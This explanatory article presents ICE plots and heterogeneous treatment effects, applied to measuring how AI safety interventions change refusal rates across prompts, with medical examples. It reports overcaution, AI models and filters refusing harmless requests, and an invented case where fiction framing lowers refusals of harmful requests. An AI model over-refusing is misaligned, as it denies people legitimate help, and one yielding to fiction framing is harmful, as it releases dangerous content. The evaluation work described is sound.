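# Individual conditional expectation plots as a way to see how a safety intervention's effect varies across prompts

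## What does it mean for a safety intervention to work differently on different prompts?

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot shows how a model's output changes as one feature of its input varies, with a separate curve for each case in the data. Statisticians use it to see differences that an average can hide. For example, if two groups of cases respond to the same change in opposite ways, the averaged curve can be flat. Averages can also hide differences in how AI language models respond to safety interventions, which are changes developers make to a model to make it safer. Developers usually report an intervention's average effect over a large test set of prompts, but an intervention that helps on average may do nothing for some prompts and worsen the answers to others.

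### What safety interventions do

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to shape how it responds to people. A safety fine-tune is meant to make the model decline dangerous requests or answer them harmlessly. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so it can affect the response to any prompt, including prompts quite unlike the training examples.

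A guardrail is a filter or an instruction around the model that blocks or changes some of its answers without changing the weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights, but Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how such a filter works in an earlier model, Fable 5. A smaller AI system, called a classifier, checks the request and the answer for restricted biology. If it flags either one, the request goes to a less capable model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate people with ordinary questions about symptoms or lab results. It retrained the classifier in August 2026, and in its tests about 85% fewer biology requests went to the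 weaker model.

The simplest guardrail is a standing text instruction that the developer places before the conversation. The term "safety intervention" covers guardrails of every kind. We write z = 1 when the intervention is in place and z = 0 when it is not.

An intervention can fail by letting a harmful answer through or by causing over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request. Evaluators need to track both, since a model that refused everything would pass any test made only of harmful requests. Across 21 models, *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.032) between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests, so one rate is a poor predictor of the other. Llama-3-8B complied with 0.30% of harmful prompts and refused 11.12% of harmless ones. Airavata refused 40.70% of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.70% of harmful ones.

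That result compares different models. When a developer makes one model more cautious, both rates may well rise together. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives figures with and without the standing instructions of its consumer chatbot. With the instructions, 98.54% of harmful requests drew a harmless response, compared with 96.34% without them, and over-refusal was 0.47%, compared with 0.09%. The instructions may not account for the whole difference, because the figures with them come only from runs with step-by-step reasoning on, while the figures without them pool runs with reasoning on and off. The trade-off is also not inevitable, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra improved on its predecessors both in handling harmful requests safely and in helping with legitimate ones.

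To measure over-refusal fairly, an evaluator wants harmless prompts that look like harmful ones. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) took harmful prompts, replaced the words that made them harmful with empty slots, and filled the slots with innocent terms to keep the form of the question while removing the danger. Even so, human safety experts agreed with only 65% of the "benign" labels they checked, so some apparent over-refusals on these prompts may be reasonable caution.

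Refusal needs a definition too. A grader (a person, a classifier or another language model) labels each answer. The grader in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) separates explicit refusals from deflections, where the model neither declines nor supplies the harmful content, and the study counts both as safe. An evaluator has to choose which behaviour to measure before asking what an intervention did to it, because the choice can reverse the conclusion. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) tracked models through five rounds of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, scoring harmful answers with one grader and compliance with another. Between the first round and the fifth, the smallest model's harmfulness fell while its compliance rose overall, so it had become safer judged by the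 content of its answers but less safe judged by its refusals.

### From one prompt to an average

Take refusal as the behaviour. A language model normally samples its answers at random from many possible ones, so it may refuse a prompt on one try and answer it on the next. What an intervention changes is the probability of refusal. Write x for the feature of the prompt under study, such as its language or the severity of the harm requested, and c_i for everything else in prompt i. Then f(x_i, c_i, z) is the probability that the model refuses prompt i, and the effect of the intervention on that prompt is

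effect on prompt i = f(x_i, c_i, 1) − f(x_i, c_i, 0).

If the model refuses a request 30% of the time without the intervention and 75% of the time with it, the effect is +45 percentage points. More refusals are good if the request is for a nerve agent recipe but bad if it is a question about allergy tablets, so the sign of the effect doesn't show whether the intervention helped.

The average effect is the mean of these differences over all prompts in the test set. The conditional average effect is the mean over only the prompts that share a given feature, such as being written in French. An intervention interacts with a feature if the intervention's effect depends on the feature's value.

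These quantities can be far apart. Suppose a test set has 1,000 harmful requests. Half ask directly for something dangerous, and half place the same kind of request in a short story.

| Invented test set | Refusal rate, z = 0 | Refusal rate, z = 1 | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 direct requests | 60% | 80% | +20 |
| 500 requests framed as fiction | 60% | 40% | −20 |
| All 1,000 requests | 60% | 60% | 0 |

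The intervention has changed the model's behaviour considerably, and it has made the model more dangerous for users who write stories. The bottom row doesn't show this, because the average effect is zero. The two conditional average effects differ by 40 points, which is the size of the interaction. The interaction also appears across the table's columns, where the fictional frame makes no difference to the refusal rate without the intervention but lowers it by 40 points with the intervention.

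Now suppose the second half of the test set had been harmless requests. The average effect would still be zero, but the intervention would be excellent, because it would raise refusals of harmful requests and lower refusals of harmless ones. This is another reason to report harmful and harmless prompts separately. But separating them only removes cancellation between the two groups, and in the fiction example the effects cancel within the harmful group.

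The average also depends on the mix of prompts in the test set. It equals the mean of the subgroup effects, each weighted by the subgroup's share of the cases (Ding, *A First Course in Causal Inference*, 2023). If 80% of the invented prompts were direct requests, the average would be 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 20 = +12 points. If only 20% were, it would be −12 points, even with the same model and intervention.

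The same identity implies that if the effect is positive in every subgroup, the average must be positive. But the average can also be positive when the effect is negative in some subgroups. For example, if an intervention raises the refusal rate by 60 points on a quarter of the prompts and lowers it by 10 points on the other three quarters, the average effect is +7.5 points.

Some evaluations already look for such differences. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) tested a safety instruction for language models in clinical use. Its main measure was the paired difference in rates with and without the instruction, and it added 13 subgroup tests and a formal test of whether the instruction's effect varied between models. Subgroup tests can only find differences between the groups that someone chose to compare. Within the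 500 direct requests above, the +20 could be a uniform rise of 20 points, or a rise of 40 points on half of the requests and no change on the rest. The table would look the same in both cases, which is why it helps to look at single prompts and draw a curve for each one.

Whether an intervention works differently on different prompts can depend on the scale used to measure its effect. Suppose it raises refusals from 50% to 90% on one kind of prompt and from 90% to about 98.8% on another. The effect is 40 percentage points on the first kind and about 9 on the second. But the effects are equal in odds (the chance of refusing divided by the chance of not refusing), which grow ninefold in both cases. Percentage points are the natural scale for deciding whether to deploy a model, since they show how many answers change. But a small effect in points may only mean that the refusal rate had little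 room left to rise.

### Why an evaluator can see both outcomes

The definition of an effect on a single case comes from the study of cause and effect in medicine and social science. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, trace this definition to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 work on randomised experiments, which Donald Rubin later extended to data from outside experiments. Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it, and the individual effect is the difference between them. But a patient either receives the treatment or does not, so one of the two outcomes is always missing. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and they usually estimate average effects over groups instead.

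Even estimating the average effect takes care. Ding simulates 500 patients for whom a treatment lowers the outcome by about 0.5 on average. If a doctor knows each patient's individual effect and treats only those the drug will not harm, comparing treated with untreated patients gives a difference of +2.17, which has the wrong sign. If the doctor tosses a coin instead, the difference is −0.55, close to the truth. The same problem arises with deployed language models. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can apply a stricter refusal boundary to users flagged as potentially high risk. Comparing refusal rates between flagged and unflagged users would mix the effect of the stricter boundary with differences in what the two groups ask for.

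An evaluator with a test set can avoid all this by running every prompt through both versions of the model. Researchers who use language models for other purposes have noticed this advantage. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) had a GPT model play survey respondents, and points out that the same simulated person could always be observed with and without a given piece of economic information. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) rewrote polite prompts as impolite ones and vice versa, sent both versions to OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, and compared the lengths of the replies.

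The two potential outcomes must belong to the same unit. Ding warns that someone whose headache persisted yesterday without aspirin and vanished today with it has not seen both outcomes, because the headache might have gone today anyway. The person yesterday and the person today are two different units. This is mostly not a problem for a language model, because a fixed model that receives a prompt in a new conversation retains nothing from an earlier run, and the evaluator can run the two versions in either order. It becomes a problem if the provider updates the model between runs, or if a memory feature carries information from one conversation to the next. The versions must also differ only in the intervention. If a reasoning setting changes along with the safety instruction, the difference measures their combined effect.

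The advantage also depends on the outcome coming from the model. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) deals with people's preferences between answers, where outcomes are again missing because each user sees only a few of the possible prompts and responses.

What remains is sampling noise. As *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) notes, a language model's output differs from draw to draw even when the input does not. One answer from each version says little about a prompt. If the model refuses a request half the time under both versions, the effect is zero, yet a single pair of answers will disagree half the time. The remedy is to draw many answers and compare refusal rates. With m answers from each version, the standard error of the estimated effect (its typical distance from the true value) is

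√{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / m},

where p₁ and p₀ are the refusal probabilities with and without the intervention. For probabilities near one half, 20 answers per version leave a standard error of about 16 points, and 400 bring it down to 3.5. A medical researcher cannot buy the missing outcome at any price. An evaluator of language models can buy as much precision as the budget allows.

Black-box access, meaning the ability to send inputs and read outputs, is enough to choose the prompts, rewrite them, collect answers under z = 0 and z = 1, and grade the answers. Getting versions both with and without the intervention can be harder. Anyone who builds on the model can add a standing instruction or leave it out, but for a fine-tune or a built-in filter, the developer has to supply the version without it. Anthropic gives some outside testers models with harmlessness training, without it, or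 both, but it limits direct access to Mythos 5.1, the configuration with looser filters, to vetted people and organisations.

An evaluator who can run the model with and without the intervention can estimate an effect for every prompt in the test set and for every rewritten form of each prompt. This soon produces thousands of noisy estimates, and the evaluator needs a way to tell from them which prompts the intervention affects and in which direction.

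## How is an individual conditional expectation plot made and read?

The ICE plot grew out of an older plot with a single averaged curve. Jerome Friedman introduced the older plot in *Greedy function approximation* (2001), alongside gradient boosting, a method that builds a predictive model by adding up many small decision trees. Such a model can predict well, but nobody can read hundreds of trees and work out how the prediction depends on one input. Friedman therefore proposed plotting the model's average output against one feature, or at most two.

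### The averaged curve

Write f(x, c) for the output of any predictive model, with x again the feature under study and c the rest of the case. The partial dependence curve is the average of f over c, taken separately at each value of x:

PD(x) = E_c[f(x, c)] = ∫ f(x, c) dP(c).

Here P is the distribution of the other features across the whole population. Nobody knows P exactly, so the estimate uses the N cases in the data:

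PD(x) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ f(x, c_i).

We compute the partial dependence curve by setting x to the same value in every case, leaving the rest of each case unchanged, running the model on all N altered cases and averaging the outputs. We then repeat this for each value of x. This only requires running the model, so it works on any black-box model.

According to Friedman, the average is a useful summary if the way f depends on x does not itself depend too strongly on c. When the model is additive, f = g(x) + h(c), the average keeps the whole shape because averaging over c gives g(x) plus a constant. Friedman also gives the multiplicative case, f = g(x)h(c), where averaging gives g(x) times a constant.

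That constant can be zero, though. Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, simulate data from Y = X₁²X₂(1 + X₃) plus noise, where the three features are independent and X₃ averages −1. The outcome depends strongly on X₁, but the partial dependence curve for X₁ is zero everywhere because 1 + X₃ averages zero. The curves from all the models they fitted to the data were also nearly flat.

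Friedman knew that interactions between features could make the average misleading, and suggested two checks. The first is to plot the average against two features at once. In a model of the titanium content of 13,317 garnets, this showed that the prediction hardly depended on gallium when zirconium was at its lowest, and depended on it more as zirconium rose. The second is to compute the curve for a few randomly chosen cases and compare those curves with the average.

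### One curve for each case

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, turned the second check into a plot of its own by drawing the curve for every case. The procedure is short:

1. Choose the feature x and a list of values for it.
2. Take the first case and keep its other features, c_1, as they are.
3. Set x to each value on the list in turn, run the model and record the output.
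4. Join the points into a line. This is the ICE curve f(x, c_1).
5. Do the same for every other case, and draw all the lines on the same axes.

The name "individual conditional expectation" describes what each curve shows, which is the model's estimate of the expected outcome as x varies, conditional on one individual's c_i. *midr* (2025), which describes a software package for explaining models, calls a single curve a "ceteris paribus" curve, from the Latin for "other things being equal".

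Goldstein and colleagues compute each curve at every value of x in the data, so 1,000 cases need a million predictions. Using only 20 values cuts that to 20,000. They also put a dot on each curve at the case's actual value of x. Every other point on the curve is a prediction for a hypothetical case, and some of these cases may be unlike anything in the data.

At any value of x, the mean height of the ICE curves is (1/N) Σᵢ f(x, c_i), which is Friedman's estimate of partial dependence. The partial dependence curve is therefore the average of the ICE curves, and computing it this way produces the ICE curves too, even if only their average is kept.

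Goldstein and colleagues show what this can cost with simulated data:

Y = 0.2X₁ − 5X₂ + 10X₂·1[X₃ ≥ 0] + noise.

The term 1[X₃ ≥ 0] equals 1 when X₃ is zero or more and 0 otherwise. The three features are independent, and each is spread evenly between −1 and 1. If X₃ is negative, the last term vanishes and Y falls by 5 for each unit of X₂. Otherwise the slope is −5 + 10 = +5. Four invented cases are enough to show the effect on the average:

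| Case | X₁ | X₃ | Output at X₂ = −1 | Output at X₂ = 0 | Output at X₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | −4.9 | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.8 | −5.1 | −0.1 | 4.9 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.3 | 5.1 | 0.1 | −4.9 |
| D | −0.5 | −0.7 | 4.9 | −0.1 | −5.1 |
| Mean | | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row is an ICE curve (without the noise), and the bottom row is the partial dependence curve. Changing X₂ across its full range moves every case by 10 units but leaves the average unchanged. Goldstein and colleagues drew 1,000 cases from the formula and fitted a boosted-tree model to them. The model's partial dependence curve for X₂ was close to flat, while its ICE curves formed two bundles of roughly straight lines, one rising and one falling.

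The average is flat only because X₃ is negative in half the cases. If X₃ were zero or more in 70% of them, the average slope would be −5 + 10 × 0.7 = +2. A reader would then see the average curve rise gently and might well accept it, although no case rises gently and 30% fall steeply.

### Centring, slopes and colour

Real ICE plots are messier than this, and Goldstein and colleagues offer three ways to make them easier to read. Their main example uses house prices from around Boston, collected in the early 1970s. The data cover 506 census tracts with 13 features each, and the outcome is a tract's median home value, between $5,000 and $50,000, according to *sklearn.datasets.load_boston*, a documentation page for the Python library scikit-learn. The library's developers removed the dataset because one feature encodes an assumption that racial segregation raises house prices, as Fairlearn's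 *Revisiting the Boston Housing Dataset* recounts, so the data are now better used as an illustration than as a guide to housing.

Goldstein and colleagues fitted a random forest (an average of many decision trees, each grown on a random resample of the data) and varied a feature named "age". They describe it as the average age of a tract's homes, but Fairlearn lists it as the proportion of owner-occupied homes built before 1940. The average curve is largely flat, with perhaps a slight fall. Some individual curves rise, but this is hard to see because the curves differ much more in height than in shape, with expensive tracts starting high on the plot and cheap ones starting low.

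A centred ICE curve removes the level. Pick a reference value x₀ and subtract each curve's height at that value:

centred curve for case i = f(x, c_i) − f(x₀, c_i).

Every curve now passes through zero at x₀, and its height anywhere else is the difference between the prediction there and the prediction at x₀. Goldstein and colleagues found the lowest or highest observed value of x the easiest reference to read. For a categorical feature, such as the language of a prompt, one category can serve as the reference. With the housing curves centred at the lowest value of "age", the predictions clearly rise for some tracts and fall for others, and the differences reach about 14% of the range of prices, or roughly $6,300. Centred curves all meet at x₀, so their narrow spacing near that point is partly a product of the method.

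The second aid is the derivative curve, ∂f(x, c_i)/∂x, which plots the slope of each ICE curve. If the model is additive, the slope at a given x is g′(x) for every case, so all the derivative curves merge into one line. To summarise how far they depart from that, Goldstein and colleagues plot the standard deviation of the slopes at each x:

s(x) = √{(1/N) Σᵢ [d_i(x) − d̄(x)]²},

where d_i(x) is the slope for case i and d̄(x) is the mean slope. In the formula with X₁, X₂ and X₃, the slopes for X₂ are +5 in half the cases and −5 in the other half, so their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 5 across the whole range. For X₁, every slope is 0.2 and the standard deviation is zero.

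The standard deviation of the slopes also shows where along x an interaction happens. As X₃ passes zero, a case's output jumps by 10X₂, upward for some cases and downward for others, and the curve is level everywhere else. In the fitted model, the slopes differed across cases almost only where X₃ was between −0.025 and 0.025. In the housing model, "age" made almost no difference below about 60%, but above that some slopes were positive and others negative.

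A curve's slope is harder to compute than its height. The output of a model made of decision trees changes in steps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Goldstein and colleagues smooth each curve before differentiating it. The textbook chapter *Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE)* calls derivative plots slow to compute and rather impractical.

To help explain why the curves differ, Goldstein and colleagues also colour each line by the value of a second feature, using one colour per category, or shades from light to dark if the feature is continuous. They coloured the centred housing curves red for tracts whose homes had more rooms than the median tract and blue for the rest. The red curves mostly rose with "age" and the blue ones mostly fell. In another example, a neural network predicted tasters' scores for about 5,000 Portuguese white wines. The average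 predicted score rose in a straight line with pH, but colouring the curves by alcohol content showed that the rise came from the stronger wines. For many of the weaker ones, the predicted score fell overall as pH rose.

### Reading the curves

If f depends only on x, all the ICE curves lie on top of one another. If other features matter but don't interact with x, the curves are parallel, with the same shape at different heights. Curves with different shapes mean that x interacts with something in c, even if the curves never cross. For example, a line that rises by 2 and a line that rises by 8 show an interaction.

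These rules hold only for the scale used on the vertical axis. In a multiplicative model with positive outputs, the curves fan out on an ordinary axis but are parallel on a logarithmic one, since log f = log g(x) + log h(c). Similarly, the refusal curves of two base prompts (original requests) may be parallel in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of refusal, but differ in shape in percentage points, because equal changes in log-odds can be unequal changes in percentage points. Goldstein and colleagues used log-odds when they plotted the predicted risk of diabetes for 332 people, and the curves still had different shapes. Some people with thick skin folds, a sign of obesity, had a much higher predicted risk than they would have had with thin ones, while for many others the curve was flat.

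An ICE plot shows that x interacts with other features, but not which ones. Colouring the curves by one feature at a time can suggest the wrong one. Tracts with larger homes probably differ from the rest in wealth and location too, so a colour pattern for rooms could come from an interaction with one of those. Colouring can also miss a feature that matters. In Liu and Hiabu's formula, the ICE curve for X₁ is a parabola that bends up or down according to the sign of X₂(1 + X₃). Because 1 + X₃ is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever X₂ is, colouring by X₂ gives each colour as many upward parabolas as downward ones. Someone who tried X₂ first could easily conclude that it was irrelevant.

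An ICE plot becomes harder to read as cases are added. Britton (2019) notes in *VINE* that the lines pile up and hide curves that might be interesting. Britton even classes ICE plots with the methods that describe a model as a whole, since in practice it is hard to pick out any single case. The usual remedies are to make the lines transparent or to draw only a random sample of them. Sampling can miss a small group. If 1% of the cases behave unusually, a random sample of 50 lines has about a 60% chance of containing none of them. The average is also hard to see among the lines, and scikit-learn's *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots* recommends drawing it on top.

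Each plot also varies only one feature. Varying two would require a surface instead of a line for every case, and hundreds of overlapping surfaces would be unreadable. So the plots don't directly show what happens when two features change together. For a case from the simulated formula with X₂ = −0.5 and X₃ below zero, raising X₂ to 0.5 lowers the output by 5, and so does moving X₃ above zero. Someone with both curves might expect the two changes together to lower the output by 10, but they leave it unchanged.

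### The model and the world

ICE curves show the interactions in the model f, which may differ from those in the process that produced the data. The two can be compared directly in the simulations, where the true formula is known, but not for Boston house prices, where it isn't. Goldstein and colleagues simulated data from Y = X₁² + X₂ plus noise, which has no interaction, and fitted a model with an extra term that allowed for one. The ICE curves for X₁ were nearly parallel parabolas, so the model had fitted little spurious interaction.

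Two models of the same data can give different curves. A figure in *Technical Report* (2019), on partial dependence, shows the predicted rent of New York apartments against their number of bathrooms for different models. The data and plotting method are the same, but the curves differ meaningfully. At most one of them can be right about rents, though each may accurately describe its own model. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) gives three reasons why a partial dependence curve departs from the truth: the learning method may be biased, its result varies with the training sample, and the average is taken over a limited number of cases. The first two also apply to each ICE curve.

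Because each curve belongs to a particular person or place, it is easy to forget that it shows a model's predictions. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) plots predicted risk against type of chest pain, and for some patients, including one highlighted as Patient 22, the predicted risk jumps between type 3 and type 4. The jump may reflect something about those patients, but the paper warns that such differences can also come from noise, overfitting or limits in the data. Goldstein and colleagues propose a visual test for this, in which a viewer tries to pick the real plot out of a line-up of simulated ones.

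*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two reasons for examining a model. An auditor wants to know how the model behaves, perhaps to find faults or check it against a legal or ethical standard, and may care about its output even for cases that never occur. A scientist wants to learn about the world through the model, so the model must be accurate and the cases realistic. Even then, a model trained only to predict shows only association. If the housing model predicts higher prices where more homes predate 1940, preserving old houses would not necessarily raise prices.

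An evaluator of a language model, like an auditor, is studying the model itself. A curve made by rewriting a prompt and counting refusals therefore measures the model's behaviour directly, with errors from sampling and grading but none from a fitted approximation. If the evaluator instead trains a second, simpler model to predict refusals from a table of prompt features and draws the ICE curves from that model's predictions, the curves describe the second model, and the evaluator has to show that it matches the first.

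## How have these plots been used to study treatments whose effects differ between people?

Researchers who study people see only one of each person's two potential outcomes, so they use a fitted model to predict the other. A common approach is to fit one model f(x, c, z) to everyone in the study, with the treatment z as an input alongside each person's features. The researcher then runs the model twice for each person, with z = 1 and with z = 0, and takes the difference as that person's predicted effect. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* uses the standard term, treatment effect heterogeneity, for variation in effects between individuals or groups.

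Donald Green and Holger Kern plotted such effects before ICE plots existed. In 2010, as Goldstein and colleagues recount, they analysed an experiment on mobilising voters with Bayesian additive regression trees (BART). BART adds up many small decision trees and limits how much any one of them can contribute. It also produces many plausible versions of the fitted model instead of one, and the spread between them shows how uncertain a prediction is. Green and Kern took Friedman's partial dependence curve and put the predicted effect on the vertical axis in place of the predicted outcome. The height of their curve at x, in the notation of dos Santos and Lopes (2018), in *Tree-Based Bayesian Treatment Effect Analysis*, slightly adapted, is

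(1/N) Σᵢ [f(x, c_i, 1) − f(x, c_i, 0)].

A curve like this could show that a reminder to vote raises turnout more among older people. But it is still an average, so opposite effects can cancel out.

### Two treatments for depression

Goldstein and colleagues used data from a clinical trial of depression treatments to draw a separate line for each patient. The trial randomly assigned patients to cognitive therapy (a type of one-to-one counselling), the antidepressant paroxetine, or a placebo. Clinicians then scored each patient's symptoms on the Hamilton scale, where a lower score means less depression. Goldstein and colleagues left out the placebo group, which gave them 156 patients with 37 recorded features each, such as age, income and earlier medication. A standard analysis that assumed the same effect for everyone had found no statistically significant difference between cognitive therapy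 and paroxetine.

They fitted a BART model to the final scores and drew an ICE plot with treatment on the horizontal axis. This axis has only two positions, cognitive therapy (z = 0) and paroxetine (z = 1), so each patient's curve is a straight line between two predictions. The average line was flat, but the individual lines crossed. Once centred at cognitive therapy, they ended anywhere from 3 points below zero to 3 points above it, meaning that the predicted score on paroxetine ranged from 3 points better to 3 points worse. Colouring the lines by marital status separated many of them. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with cognitive therapy and unmarried patients with paroxetine.

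Goldstein and colleagues call this range highly clinically significant, and it covers almost 20% of the range of observed scores. However, the usual threshold for a clinically significant difference is 3 points, so only patients at the two ends of the range reach it. The model explained about 40% of the variation in the scores it was trained on, which is weak evidence of how well it would predict scores for new patients. In support of an interaction, the real plot stood out when Goldstein and colleagues placed it among plots simulated without one.

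Working directly with the trial's data, DeRubeis, Cohen and colleagues (2014) found a similar pattern in *The Personalized Advantage Index* using a simpler method, ordinary regression. They had 154 patients, 104 on medication and 50 in therapy. Five features changed the difference between the treatments. Being married or living with a partner, being unemployed, having more stressful life events and having tried more antidepressants before all favoured therapy, while having a personality disorder favoured medication. To predict each patient's score under each treatment, they fitted the regression to the other 153 patients.

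Their worked example shows why colouring a plot by one characteristic can mislead. The patient was unmarried, which by itself pointed to medication, but was also unemployed, had tried two antidepressants and had no personality disorder. Together, these other characteristics outweighed marital status. The predicted scores were 13.0 with therapy and 18.6 with medication, an advantage of 5.6 points for therapy.

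DeRubeis and colleagues could test such predictions because patients had been randomly assigned, so some received the treatment that the regression predicted would be better for them and others received the opposite one. Among the 92 patients with a predicted advantage of at least 3 points, those who received the better-predicted treatment finished 3.58 points lower on average than those who did not. Across all 154 patients the gap was 1.78 points, which could well be chance (p = 0.09). *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Personalized Medicine with Software* (2014) estimates from the same trial that choosing treatments with a model would improve scores by 0.84 points over choosing at random. That is close to half of 1.78, as expected, because random choice already gives half the patients their better treatment.

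These results are probably somewhat optimistic. DeRubeis and colleagues predicted each patient's scores with a regression fitted to the other patients, but they had chosen its features from earlier analyses of the whole trial, so each patient had still influenced the model that predicted their scores.

### The effect curve

With the treatment on the horizontal axis, the plot gives one number per patient, the predicted effect, and any other feature can enter only as a colour. Dos Santos and Lopes put the other feature on the axis instead. They adapted Green and Kern's formula by leaving out the average, so that each person has a separate curve:

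effect curve for person i = f(x, c_i, 1) − f(x, c_i, 0).

Take an invented patient and let x be the number of antidepressants the patient has already tried.

| Antidepressants tried (x) | Predicted score, cognitive therapy (z = 0) | Predicted score, paroxetine (z = 1) | Effect of paroxetine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 | −2 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 11 | 13 | +2 |

The two middle columns are ordinary ICE curves, one for each treatment. Both rise, so the model predicts more severe symptoms for a patient who has tried more drugs, whichever treatment comes next. The last column is the effect curve. It crosses zero, so the better treatment changes from paroxetine to cognitive therapy as x increases. If this patient has tried one drug, the plot with treatment on its horizontal axis would show a level line at 10, with no sign that the effect depends on x. In general, the rise or fall of that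 line equals the effect curve's value at the patient's actual x.

An effect curve is level when x doesn't change the treatment's effect, even if the outcome depends heavily on x. Suppose each earlier drug added 2 points under both treatments. Both ICE curves would be steep, but their difference would be level. Zero also matters more than on an ordinary ICE plot, because it separates cases where the treatment raises the outcome from cases where it lowers it. Centring an effect curve would remove this information.

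### When is the height of the curve a causal effect?

The formula subtracts one prediction from another. For the difference to estimate what the treatment does, dos Santos and Lopes make two assumptions. The first is unconfoundedness:

(Y(0), Y(1)) ⊥ Z | (x, c).

In words, among people with the same recorded features, who receives the treatment has nothing to do with how they would fare under either option. The assumption fails if doctors give paroxetine to the patients who seem most unwell and the data don't record what the doctors noticed. The second assumption is overlap:

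0 < P(Z = 1 | x, c) < 1.

Every kind of person must have some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of not receiving it. If no doctor ever prescribed paroxetine to patients over 80, a model would still make predictions for them, but only by extrapolating from younger patients.

A randomized trial meets both conditions by design. Without random assignment, even data that meet both can give a poor effect curve, as dos Santos and Lopes found in a simulation. They took six measurements of 985 infants from the Infant Health and Development Program and made up the treatment and its results. The true effect depended only on how many weeks early the infant was born, rising in steps from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A correct plot for weeks of prematurity would show these same steps for every infant, and the plots for the other five features would show flat lines.

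In the simulation, infants whose birth weight was low relative to their head circumference (both standardised) had an 84% chance of treatment, and the others had a 16% chance. The first group's outcomes were also 2 units higher for reasons unrelated to treatment. If the groups are equal in size, this alone adds about 1.4 units to the unadjusted difference in average outcome between treated and untreated infants, which is more than the largest true effect.

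The model had both measurements, so unconfoundedness held. Overlap also held, because the chances of treatment were 16% and 84%. BART still included part of the difference between the groups in its estimate of the treatment effect. This happened because a decision tree splits on one feature at a time, so it needs many splits to represent a rule that compares two features, and BART is built to prefer simple trees. As a remedy, dos Santos and Lopes tested giving the model one more input, the propensity score, which is each infant's probability of treatment given the recorded features. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) over 1,000 repetitions.

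| Inputs to the BART model | Error in the average effect | Error in individual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Six features only | 0.391 | 0.577 |
| Six features and the true propensity score | 0.068 | 0.284 |
| Six features and a score estimated with BART | 0.246 | 0.414 |
| Six features and a score estimated with logistic regression | 0.203 | 0.482 |
| Six features and a random number | 0.416 | 0.580 |

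With the true score, the effect curves showed distinct groups of infants, and most of the false patterns for the other five features disappeared. But nobody knows the true score outside an experiment, and the estimated scores helped much less. Individual effects were also harder to recover than the average in every row. Even with the true score, the typical error for one infant was 0.284, although the effects ranged only from 0 to 1.

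### When is its shape causal?

An effect curve involves two variables, the treatment z and the feature x. The assumptions of unconfoundedness and overlap in z concern the curve's height, which is the effect of the treatment at a given x. Determining whether changing x would change that effect also requires assumptions about x.

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, worked out these assumptions for partial dependence and ICE plots. They noticed that Friedman's formula for partial dependence is the same as the back-door adjustment, a formula that the computer scientist Judea Pearl derived in 1993 for estimating causal effects from data without an experiment:

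E[Y | do(X = x)] = ∫ E[Y | X = x, C = c] dP(c).

The term do(X = x) means that someone sets X to x, rather than observing that value. The formula gives the causal effect of X if the other features c meet the back-door condition. This requires that no feature in c is a consequence of X, and that c blocks every "back-door path", meaning every route by which a common cause could make X and the outcome vary together.

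Zhao and Hastie use the Boston housing data to compare a raw trend with an ICE plot. In the raw data, homes farther from the city's employment centres cost more. In the ICE plot for distance, the predicted price falls with distance, with most of the drop very close to the centres. The ICE plot holds crime and the other features fixed, although location probably influences some of them, so it shows the direct effect of distance and leaves out any effect distance has through crime. The raw trend is closer to the total effect. A buyer choosing between two otherwise identical districts needs the direct effect, while someone asking how moving a district would change its prices needs the total effect.

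The second part fails when x is a proxy for a variable missing from the data. Every ICE curve for air pollution in the same data drops sharply at about the same level of nitrogen oxides. Zhao and Hastie say that pollution may cause the drop or may only be a proxy for another variable that does. They also describe a medical model that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. An ICE curve for asthma would show a lower predicted risk when asthma is present, and a hospital that read the curve as causal might send asthma patients home.

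Marital status in the depression trial has a similar problem. The trial assigned treatments at random, so a difference in paroxetine's effect between married and unmarried patients can be real even though nobody assigned marriages. But marriage itself may not cause the difference. Married patients may have more support at home or steadier incomes, and one of these may make therapy work better for them. The effect curve for marital status shows a predicted difference between married and unmarried patients, which does not imply that a patient who marries will start to respond better to therapy.

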